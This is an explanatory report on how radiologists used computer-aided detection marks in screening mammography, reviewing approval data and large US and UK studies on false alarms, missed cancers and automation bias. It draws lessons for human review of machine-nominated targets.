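# Computer-aided detection in mammography as evidence about humans checking machine flags

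## Computer marks on mammograms and the question they raise about target review

Screening mammography is routine breast X-ray imaging of women who have no symptoms, done to find cancers early. A reader, usually a radiologist, examines each set of images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or let her go until the next round. Nearly all of the women are healthy. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) linked 625,625 American screening examinations to tumour registries and counted 3,159 breast cancers within the following year, about five per 1,000 examinations.

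Readers miss some of these cancers. Reviews of interval cancers (cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one) suggest that 16% to 27% already showed some abnormality on the earlier films (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*). Sometimes the reader never looks directly at the abnormality, and sometimes the reader sees it but judges it harmless.

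Engineers developed computer-aided detection (CAD) mainly to catch the oversights. The software analyses a digital copy of the mammogram and places marks, which British studies call prompts, on areas that look suspicious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker system in June 1998 to minimise "observational oversights", according to the approval order in its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. American clinics adopted the technology widely after 2002. CAD here means this generation of software, which came before deep learning. The AI screening software that succeeded it usually gives the whole examination a risk score as well as marks.

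### The intended order of reading

The instructions for CAD varied little from one product to the next. In FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a system called Second Look, they run as follows:

1. The reader examines the films in the ordinary way and decides whether the woman needs further tests.
2. Only then does the reader turn to a paper printout, on which the software has drawn ellipses around possible masses and rectangles around possible clusters of calcium specks.
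3. The reader looks back at the original films in each marked place.
4. The reader makes the final decision from the films and the clinical information, never from the printout.

If the printout carries no marks, the reader need not look again, but should not drop a suspicion from the first look. Gilbert and colleagues, whose British readers wrote down their findings before opening the marks, stress that a reader should recall a suspicious case even when the software has left it unmarked. Stephen Taplin, a physician who led a study of CAD at a Seattle health cooperative, gave the same advice in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2006), saying that radiologists "must continue to rely on their own judgment".

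If readers follow this procedure exactly, the marks can add recalls but never remove one, so readers catch at least as many cancers as before, and the only drawback is some extra false alarms. FDA staff accordingly wrote that Second Look did not increase the potential for missed lesions when readers used it as labelled. This reasoning assumes that the first look is as thorough as it would be without the software, and that readers never dismiss a suspicious area because the software didn't mark it.

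The studies behind the approvals could test these assumptions only in part. For Second Look, ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms and recommended further work-up for 657 women before seeing the marks and 677 afterwards, a small increase. But this comparison cannot show whether the radiologists read differently at the first look because they knew marks would follow. Something may have changed how they read, since they recommended work-up in 16.6% of cases at the first look, compared with 13.3% in the preceding months. The FDA summary treats this difference as ordinary variability. If anything, it suggests that the radiologists were more cautious during the study, but its cause is unknown.

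Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA record for a system approved in 2013, describes a later approval study in which twelve radiologists read 240 cases, locked in their unaided findings and then switched the software on. The share of cancers they recalled rose from 91.9% to 93.4%. The share of cancer-free cases they correctly did not recall also rose, from 65.5% to 70.3%, which could not happen if the second stage only added recalls. Some readers must have dropped suspicions they had recorded minutes before. On balance this did no harm in the study, and a second look might have changed their minds even without the software. Still, these readers did not quite follow the one-way procedure that made CAD look safe in principle, in which the software can only add recalls.

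### Measures of accuracy, and why rarity matters

Four measures recur in this literature. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer. The base rate is the share of all women examined who have cancer.

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and five have cancer. A reader with 80% sensitivity recalls four of the five. If the reader's specificity is 90%, they also wrongly recall a tenth of the other 995 women, or about 100.

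| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Not recalled | 1 | about 895 | about 896 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Only four of about 104 recalls are cancers, so the positive predictive value is about 4%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Because so few of the women screened have cancer, the second term in the denominator (healthy women who are recalled) is much larger than the first. Even if a reader correctly clears nine in ten healthy women, 96 of every 100 women recalled do not have cancer.

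These round numbers are close to American practice, where Lehman and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 91.6% for mammograms read with CAD. Other countries recall far fewer women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a large Swedish trial in which specificity was 98.5%. At that specificity, the example would have about 15 false recalls instead of 100, and roughly one recall in five would find a cancer.

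Changing the base rate has an even larger effect. Many experiments use an enriched test set, which has a far higher share of cancers than real screening, because a study with five cancers per 1,000 films would need a huge number of films to measure sensitivity. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reanalysed a British experiment in which 60 of the 180 cases were cancers. With the same accuracy as before, the reader from the example would recall 48 of those cancers and 12 of the healthy cases, so 80% of the recalls would be right. A reader who gets used to such a set learns to expect a suspicion, or a mark, to be right more often than it is in real screening. Gilbert and colleagues tried to correct this by training their readers for two months on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%.

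Most CAD marks in screening were false, so readers dismissed most of them. One system of the period, MammoReader, marked at least one cancerous region in 89.3% of test cases with cancer. It also placed an average of 3.32 false marks on each cancer-free case, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*. At that rate, the software would make about 3,300 false marks in screening 1,000 women. Five of those women would have cancer, and the reader would find four of the cancers without the software. In the most favourable case Lehman and colleagues could find in the literature, CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth. The reader would then find one more cancer per 1,000 women, but would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so.

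Despite its high average sensitivity, the software was weaker on the cases where readers most needed help. Second Look marked 85% of 930 cancers that were diagnosed from the screening film, but it marked the cancer on only 62.7% of 177 earlier films where the original reader had overlooked it. MammoReader marked 39 of 53 lesions that all three reviewing radiologists thought worth a recall, but only 26 of 56 that just one of them did. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the average error rates of person and machine can mislead, because much depends on whether the two fail on the same cases.

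These figures are for old software and are now of historical interest, but a gap in the method is still relevant. FDA's estimate that Second Look would cut missed cancers by at least 26.2% came from running the program on stored films and assuming how often radiologists would act on a correct mark. It did not account for any change in how radiologists searched the films themselves.

### Automation bias and its two errors

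Psychologists who study pilots had reason to expect such a change. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search or judgement. Alberdi and colleagues, using a definition from the aviation literature, describe the measurable effect as a person making more errors with the aid than on the same task without it. Showing automation bias therefore requires comparing aided with unaided work, not just finding errors made with the aid.

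The phrase comes from work by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in a simulated flight and divided the errors into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on something because the machine did not flag it, as when a reader of mammograms fails to recall a woman with cancer because the software did not mark the cancer. A commission error is accepting something wrong because the machine indicated it, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark.

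Linda Skitka and colleagues then found both errors in students doing a simulated monitoring task. The experimenters told the students that the automated aid was fallible and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Students with the aid did better than students without it when it worked properly but worse when it failed, and many followed it even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be right. Expertise does not reliably protect against such errors. In a study of spelling and grammar checkers that Alberdi and colleagues cite, mistakes the checker missed harmed the work of skilled writers more than that of less skilled ones.

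The two errors come from the habits of acting on a mark and relaxing when there is none. Both habits are useful when the machine is right. Acting on a correct mark catches a cancer the reader would have missed, and relaxing over a correctly unmarked film saves effort. But after thousands of false marks, a reader may stop acting on marks altogether while still taking a clean printout as reassurance, which would be the worst combination for the patient.

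In a sample of 861 cancer-free cases, the readers studied by Gilbert and colleagues recalled 7% of those with a mark and 2% of those without. This gap would appear if readers acted on marks, if they relaxed when there were none, or if the same odd-looking tissue prompted both the marks and the recalls. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the same films read with and without the software.

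An unmarked cancer is any cancer on which the software placed no correct mark, whether the film had no marks at all or only marks in the wrong places. Both were common among the 312 cancers for which Gilbert and colleagues had full data. The software left 108 films blank and marked another 85 only in places away from the cancer. Doctors diagnosed many of the 312 cancers only years later, and these may have been barely visible at the time. A blank film may reassure the reader, whereas a stray mark may draw attention to the wrong part of the breast, and there is no reason to assume that the two are equally harmful.

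### The comparison with target review

A target nomination is a machine's proposal that a person, building or object be considered for attack. A reviewer, such as an analyst or officer, checks the proposal against other information and accepts or rejects it. As in CAD, software searches more material than people could and flags some of it, and a trained person is supposed to supply the judgement. Mammography is a useful comparison because it usually becomes clear whether a woman had cancer. A recalled woman has further tests, and a cancer that a reader missed tends to show itself later, so registries can match the diagnosis to the earlier film. Researchers can therefore count misses as well as false alarms. Almost no measurements of this kind are public for target review, and when a reviewer wrongly rejects a nomination, or the machine fails to make one, nobody may ever find out.

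The question is which of the effects measured in mammography to expect among reviewers of nominated targets. Alberdi and colleagues defend reasoning from aviation to breast screening because pilots and readers both search a complex display for a rare and important pattern, and because misses and false alarms both have harmful consequences. That may hold for target review as well. But a reader looks at every woman's films, marked or not, while a reviewer who receives only nominations has no unflagged cases on which to become less vigilant. Outsiders also generally don't know the base rate among nominated targets, so they can't repeat the calculation that gave 4% for recalls. And the accuracy of a mammography program from 1998 doesn't indicate how accurate a targeting system is. If anything carries over, it will be how trained people behave when a machine has pointed at something or failed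 to.

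## American screening practice with and without the software, 1998 to 2009

### Approval, payment and adoption

When the FDA approved ImageChecker in 1998, the supporting evidence came from test sets of stored mammograms. Radiologists found almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device and about 80 without it, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*. In ordinary screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer, a gain of that size would mean one more cancer found for every 2,500 women screened. That would be worthwhile but very hard to detect in a single clinic's records.

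Insurers began paying for CAD before anyone had looked for this gain on a large scale in everyday practice. In 2001 Congress required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. According to Lehman and colleagues, American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population.

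Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, offered several reasons for CAD's popularity in an editorial that Yee (2011) summarised in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. Manufacturers built CAD into the digital mammography machines that clinics were buying anyway, and Medicare paid $16.50 per use in 2008. Berry thought that radiologists also found the marks comforting, perhaps wrongly, and that a radiologist sued over a missed cancer might use the absence of a mark as a defence. None of these reasons depends on CAD finding more cancers. By 2015 Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at more than $400 million a year.

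### Seven facilities before and after adoption

In April 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on CAD in everyday practice. Ridley (2007) reported in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* that an editorial predicted the study would "surprise and disappoint most mammographers".

Fenton's team used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The records covered 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Within a year of screening, 2,351 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Thirty-six facilities never used CAD during the study. The other seven adopted ImageChecker partway through and used it for 18 months on average, so the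 team could compare their results with CAD to their own earlier results and to those of the 36 facilities without it.

| | Never used CAD | Adopters, before CAD | Adopters, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Women with cancer | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
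| Positive predictive value | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The clearest change was in false alarms. Specificity fell by three percentage points at the facilities that adopted CAD, and biopsies rose by about 20%. With tens of thousands of healthy women in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain either change. These facilities had recalled fewer women than the other 36 before they adopted CAD and recalled more afterwards, so the rise was more than a drift back towards the average. Leaving out each facility's first three months with CAD made little difference to the results, and the team found no sign that the effect faded with time.

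The change in sensitivity is far less certain, because only 156 cancers arose among the women screened with CAD. The radiologists recalled 131 of those women. At their earlier sensitivity they would have recalled about 125, so the improvement from 80.4% to 84.0% amounts to about six cancers, and it was not statistically significant. Fenton's team calculated that a reliable measurement would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

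This uncertainty affects the study's best-known estimate, that CAD leads to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. The increase in recalls, about 31 per 1,000 mammograms, is well established, but the number of additional cancers is very uncertain. With about 5.5 cancers per 1,000, an increase of 3.6 percentage points in sensitivity would find about 0.2 more cancers, and 31 divided by 0.2 is about 155. The detection rate, however, rose by only 0.05 per 1,000, which would mean more than 600 recalls per additional cancer.

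A radiologist who recalls more women will usually catch more cancers, even without getting any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. To measure that ability separately from the tendency to recall, Fenton's team estimated a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women recalled as the radiologist's threshold for recall varies. The area under it is the probability that, given one mammogram with cancer and one without, the radiologist will find the one with cancer more suspicious. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. After adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the team estimated an area of 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it (P = 0.005).

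The unadjusted figures do not suggest such a large drop in overall accuracy. A common textbook assumption is that readers' levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy women and one for women with cancer. Under that assumption, the adopters' results before and after CAD lie on almost the same ROC curve, with an area of about 0.935 in both cases. That would mean their radiologists became more willing to recall women but no less able to recognise cancer. The finding of lower overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustment and on the comparison with facilities that never used CAD, and it deserves less confidence than the rise in recalls.

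CAD also seems to have changed which cancers radiologists found. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, often shows up as calcium specks, which CAD marks well. DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers detected at the seven facilities. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, saw this as a benefit, arguing that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that they would never trouble the woman, or that mammography without CAD would catch them in time. The study could not settle this because it followed the women for only about a year.

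### Two larger studies of the film era

Fenton and colleagues studied the question again in 2011, using 1.6 million mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. According to Yee's 2011 report, the false-positive rate typically rose from 8% to 9%, a smaller increase than in the first study. The detection rate fell from 3.6 to 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Detection of invasive cancers fell from 2.8 to 2.3 per 1,000, while detection of DCIS rose slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9.

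That fall alone doesn't show that radiologists missed more cancers. The detection rate depends on how many of the women have cancer as well as on how well radiologists read mammograms, and both can change over eight years. How advanced the invasive cancers were when found is more useful evidence, because a tool that catches cancers earlier should find them smaller. These results don't suggest earlier detection. The average tumour measured 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm after it, and the cancer had not reached the lymph nodes in 73% of cases before and 74% after. The share in stage III, an advanced stage, rose from 6% to 9%.

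A third study by the same group, published in 2013, was somewhat more favorable to CAD. It covered 409,459 mammograms of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 in Medicare. Yee reports the results as odds ratios in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Women screened at sites with CAD had higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis (1.17) and about the same incidence of invasive cancer. Their invasive cancers were slightly more likely to be stage I (1.06) and less likely to be stages II to IV (0.92). They also had more follow-up, including further mammograms (1.28) and biopsies (1.10).

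This pattern would appear if CAD was finding invasive cancers a little sooner, but also if the sites with CAD served women who came for screening more regularly. It is hard to judge how much finding the additional DCIS helped women of these ages. Fenton doubted that treating it would benefit a woman of 80, who may well die of something else before it causes harm.

### Digital mammography from 2003 to 2009

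Most of the evidence so far came from film mammograms, which the software had to read from scanned copies. Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms. In their study, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities in the same consortium interpreted 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it. The CAD group included 2,520 cancers, compared with 156 in Fenton's first study.

| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
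|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11) |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15) |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.39 (1.03 to 1.87) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50) |

Only the difference in DCIS is larger than chance would readily explain. The interval for sensitivity still limits how much CAD could have helped. From a baseline of 87.3%, an odds ratio of 1.10 would raise sensitivity to about 88.3%, a gain of about one percentage point, and an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower it to about 80.5%, a loss of about seven points. The eight-point gain in the 1998 test sets is far outside this range.

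The rise in false alarms had disappeared. The newer software may have placed fewer false marks, or radiologists may have learned to ignore them. Radiologists had reason to ignore the marks, since even in Lehman and colleagues' most favourable case, they found one extra cancer per 1,000 women and had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to do so.

The ratio is worse if the software finds only 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women, as Fenton's first study implied. A radiologist would then dismiss between 10,000 and 20,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. A radiologist who screened 5,000 women a year would see about one useful mark annually, which is a poor basis for learning to trust the marks.

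The most troubling result in the study comes from the 107 of 271 radiologists who interpreted some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), while their specificity was about the same. Because this analysis compares radiologists with themselves, the result can't come from weaker readers choosing to use CAD.

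Lehman and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about this subgroup result, with good reason. The interval only just excludes 1, and the study examined many subgroups, some of which will show a difference by chance. The 107 radiologists used CAD for a median of 93% of examinations, so the unaided side of the comparison is small. Its 45,990 examinations would include about 230 cancers at a rate of five per 1,000. The radiologists would have missed about 38 of these at the lower sensitivity and about 24 at the higher one, a difference of some 14 or 15 cancers. The difference may also reflect different patients or routines in the places where the radiologists worked without CAD.

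### What the objections change

None of these studies assigned women or radiologists to CAD at random, an objection CAD's defenders raised at once. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, pointed out in Ridley's 2007 report that the CAD users in Fenton's first study had less experience than other radiologists and that their patients had a lower risk of cancer. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between facilities, which showed the drop in the area under the ROC curve. It hardly affects the before-and-after comparison, which showed the jump in recalls, because patients and radiologists at the seven facilities changed little when those facilities adopted CAD.

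The digital study is more open to confounding. Among the women examined with CAD, 73% had last had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the women examined without it. Frequent screening lowers measured sensitivity, because the previous round has already removed the easy cancers and those that remain are small. In Fenton's first data set, sensitivity was 77.3% among women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88.2% among those screened 21 to 27 months earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this difference and several others, but they acknowledge that radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. A gap of two percentage points in sensitivity could easily come from something they didn't measure. The one large randomised trial, in England, compared a single reader using CAD with two readers, so it didn't isolate the effect of adding CAD.

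Fenton's team also knew only whether a facility had CAD in a given month, not how radiologists had used it on any given mammogram. Six of the seven facilities reported using it for every mammogram and the seventh for 80%, so mammograms read without it can have diluted the effect only slightly. Misuse could be a more serious problem. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the consultant Bonnie Rush complains of radiologists who look at the marks before the images, which reverses the procedure on the label. Fenton agreed that doctors in daily practice probably follow the procedure less strictly than doctors in a trial.

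If that is right, CAD might have done better with more disciplined users. But the studies measure what happened when radiologists used it in ordinary practice, under time pressure and without an experimenter watching. That measurement is more useful for learning how people check a machine's flags at work.

Some specialists objected that the software was out of date. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, said the technology had improved greatly since the years covered by the 2011 study, 1998 to 2006. This objection weakens any inference from the film studies to later products, especially about the number of false alarms. It weakens Lehman and colleagues' study of digital mammograms much less, in which leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. All of these programs date from 2009 or earlier, so their successes and failures don't show how accurate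 AI screening software is.

### Earlier detection and the yearly count

Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, made a deeper criticism in a 2011 conference talk. He argued that CAD could work exactly as intended without changing the number of cancers detected each year. Suppose 100 new cancers appear in a population each year. Radiologists miss 20 of them without CAD and 10 with it, but in both cases they find the missed ones at the next yearly screen.

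| | New cancers | Left over from last year | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Detection rises only in the first year. After that there are fewer leftover cancers to find, and the count returns to 100. The benefit continues, because ten women a year learn of their cancer a year sooner. But a researcher who compares detection rates over several years will see almost none of it. The equal detection rates in Fenton's first study and in Lehman and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence against CAD.

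Sensitivity has a related problem, which Levman (2013) illustrates in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*. These studies count a cancer as missed only if a doctor diagnoses it within about a year of the negative screen. If it stays hidden until the next screen, they count the earlier mammogram as correctly read. In the example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year by screening, and another 200 are found after a negative screen. Its measured sensitivity is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. CAD then helps it find 100 more cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the next screen, which raises measured sensitivity to 900 ÷ 1,100, or 81.8%. But the true sensitivity before CAD was 800 ÷ 1,100, or 72.7%, because those 100 cancers were already present. Measured sensitivity therefore rises by less than two percentage points, although the real improvement is about nine.

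Levman concludes that this substantially affects Fenton's 2007 and 2011 studies. The argument applies equally to Lehman and colleagues, who followed women for 12 months or until the next screen, whichever came first. The upper limit of about one percentage point on the gain in their study therefore applies only to *measured* sensitivity, and the true gain could be several times larger.

However, this effect can shrink a real gain in sensitivity almost to nothing but can't turn it into a loss, because adding the same number of detected cancers to the numerator and denominator always makes the fraction bigger. Levman suggests that the effect may help explain why facilities without CAD had higher sensitivity in the 2011 study. By Levman's own arithmetic, it could do so only in combination with some other difference between the facilities. For the same reason, it can't account for the lower sensitivity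 with CAD among the 107 radiologists.

Nishikawa preferred studies in which each radiologist records a decision before and after seeing the marks. In seven such studies combined, radiologists detected 9.3% more cancers and made 12.4% more recalls after seeing the marks. Because these studies compare two readings of the same mammogram, the timing of detection doesn't distort them. But, as in the Second Look approval study, radiologists may do the first reading differently because they know that marks will follow. As Nishikawa acknowledged, they may hurry through it, which would make CAD appear to find cancers they would have found without it. They might instead read more carefully than usual to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues, and nobody knows which tendency is stronger.

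Comparisons of separate groups measure the effect of any loss of vigilance but tend to miss the benefit of earlier detection. Comparisons within a single reading count every cancer the marks add, but they don't measure such a loss. This may explain why Nishikawa found average increases in detection of less than 2% in the first kind of study and more than 5% in the second, without either kind being simply wrong.

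Outcomes that earlier detection should change would be better evidence. Nishikawa recommended looking at tumour size and stage, and the findings on these are mixed. Fenton's 2011 study found no improvement in size or lymph node involvement and somewhat more stage III cancer. The 2013 study found a small shift towards earlier stages.

If CAD catches cancers that radiologists would have overlooked, it should reduce interval cancers, those diagnosed in the months after a clear mammogram. Andy Smith, a scientist at Hologic, which owned the maker of ImageChecker, noted a decrease in Fenton's 2007 data. The rate fell from about 1.0 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to about 0.8 after it, but the second figure is based on only 25 cancers. Lehman and colleagues had 375 interval cancers in their CAD group, and the rate was slightly higher with CAD than without. Their odds ratio was 1.14, with a confidence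 interval starting at 0.87, so their data are consistent with a reduction of at most about 13%.

Nishikawa's and Levman's objections weaken this result less than they weaken the others, but they still apply in part. If CAD finds a cancer that next year's screen would have found anyway, the rate of interval cancers doesn't change, because that cancer would never have surfaced between screens. In a country where most women return every year or two, much of CAD's benefit could come from finding such cancers earlier. The result does make it unlikely that CAD prevented a large share of interval cancers.

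### Whether CAD caused missed cancers

Two conclusions are possible from these studies, and Lehman and colleagues draw both when they write that CAD does not improve accuracy and "may result in missed cancers". The first is well supported, at least for the accuracy that registries can measure. Across several hundred facility-years, none of the four studies found a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, and Lehman and colleagues' data rule out a large one. Earlier detection may hide a modest benefit, but a gain as large as the one in the test sets, where radiologists found eight extra cancers per 100, should still have shown up.

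The second conclusion holds only if CAD made radiologists worse at finding cancer than they would have been without it, and the evidence for this is weak. In the full digital study, the lower sensitivity with CAD could easily be due to chance. The significant result comes from the 107 radiologists, and that comparison has weaknesses. The fall in detection in the 2011 study could have other causes.

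CAD could plausibly lead radiologists to miss cancers that it leaves unmarked. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, took the 2011 results as a warning that radiologists might be growing complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcium specks. Fenton's co-author Carl D'Orsi advised colleagues in 2007 never to dismiss a suspicious finding because CAD had not marked it, which suggests that he thought some were doing so. Experiments have tested this directly, using cancers known to be unmarked. It can't be tested with the registries, because they record the radiologist's decision and whether the woman had cancer, but not where CAD placed its marks. A missed cancer may be one that CAD left unmarked, or one that it marked correctly and the radiologist dismissed along with thousands of false marks.

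## Whether readers act on correct marks

A correct mark can help only if the reader acts on it. In the two studies most favourable to CAD, one reader with the software found about as many cancers as two readers without it. The single readers might have found more, because readers in one of those studies and in later experiments passed over cancers that the software had marked correctly.

### One reader with CAD compared with two readers

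Breast screening in England normally relies on double reading, in which two people interpret each mammogram. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led a trial called CADET II to test whether CAD could replace the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the team randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women were therefore in the third group. The main results compare the two methods on the same mammograms, from 28,204 women in that group.

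| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The single reader with CAD found almost the same number of cancers but recalled about 140 more women than the two readers did. Arbitration may explain part of the difference in recalls. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers settled the case, according to NEJM Clinician, whereas the single reader had no such check. Gilbert recommended adding a check in single reading, in an interview for AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008).

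Both methods led to a recall for 170 of the 227 cancers. Only double reading caught another 29, and only the single reader with CAD caught the other 28. The total excludes any cancer that both methods missed, so their true sensitivity was lower than the 87% or 88% that the table implies, as Gilbert's team acknowledged.

In CADET II, one reader using CAD matched two readers, but the trial didn't measure how much CAD helped because it had no group of women whose films a single reader interpreted without it. Earlier research had found that double reading raises cancer detection by 4% to 14%. If that held in the trial, one reader without CAD would have found roughly 175 to 191 of the cancers, and CAD added roughly 7 to 23. This is indirect evidence of a benefit.

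Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, came closer to making the missing comparison. His practice used double reading until 2003, then switched to single reading with CAD. The same nine radiologists read 112,413 mammograms as first readers during double reading and 118,808 with CAD. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports the results.

| | First reader alone | Both readers | One reader with CAD |
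|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.2% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.12 | 4.46 | 4.20 |

Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, concludes that CAD makes a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. The recall rate was significantly lower for a single reader with CAD than for double reading, while the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. These radiologists had each used CAD on an average of 13,201 mammograms, compared with 821 for those in Fenton's first study.

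However, the nine-point gain over the first reader is probably too large. The second reader found 0.34 cancers per 1,000 that the first had missed, and all of these counted as misses in the first reader's sensitivity. A radiologist working alone with CAD had no second reader to catch such misses, and many of them would have surfaced only at the next screen, too late to count. This is the problem with measured sensitivity that Levman described. If none of the cancers that only the second reader found had come to light within the year, the first reader's sensitivity would have been about 87%, and the advantage of CAD about three points. The detection rate rose only from 4.12 to 4.20 per 1,000. Gromet's results still favour CAD, but they are consistent with a fairly small benefit.

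### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Gilbert's team reviewed 201 of the cancers in CADET II for which they knew where the software had placed its marks. AuntMinnie reported that the reader with CAD had recalled 160 of these and passed over 16 that the software had marked correctly. The breakdown by type of abnormality suggests that the software had also marked the 160 correctly, which would mean that readers dismissed about 9% of correctly marked cancers. In an earlier analysis, described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, Gilbert put the share at 12%. If the readers had recalled those 16 women, the number of cancers found with CAD would have risen from 198 to 214, 15 more than two readers found.

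Gilbert's team could not explain these decisions by breast density, cancer size, or the size and number of the marks. The cancer's visibility did make a difference. Readers dismissed the mark on 12 of 31 subtle cancers, but on only four of the more obvious ones.

They also dismissed four of the seven correct marks on parenchymal distortions, areas where the breast tissue is pulled out of shape, often without a distinct lump. According to Yee (2010), in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*, double reading caught seven cancers of this kind that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD caught one that double reading missed. Jonathan James and colleagues, who analysed these cases, attributed the difference to the software, which looks for a dense centre that distortions lack. But if the four dismissed marks were on cancers that only the two readers caught,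 more than half of the difference came from the person using CAD.

The true rate of dismissal was probably higher than 9%, because a cancer would not be among the 227 if the reader with CAD dismissed a correct mark and the two other readers also missed it.

Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Clinically missed cancer* (2012) by using cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. They collected 300 film examinations, 66 with a missed cancer and 234 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Eight radiologists read each case without CAD and then with it. Sensitivity rose by 9.9% and recalls by 12.1%, both in relative terms. According to an early report of the experiment, Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, sensitivity rose from 58% to 64% and the number of healthy women recalled rose from 76 to 85. A combined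 measure of accuracy improved from 0.641 to 0.659, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06).

On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of correct marks. This figure appears to cover only cancers that a radiologist had missed again at the first look, since they eventually recalled 64% of all the cancers. A gain of six percentage points is about four cancers per radiologist. If those four came from the 29% of correct marks that radiologists acted on, the software had marked about 14 overlooked cancers for each radiologist, who dismissed ten of them. Acting on all 14 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. But the radiologists would have had to tell those 14 apart from about 600 false marks that the software also placed on these cases.

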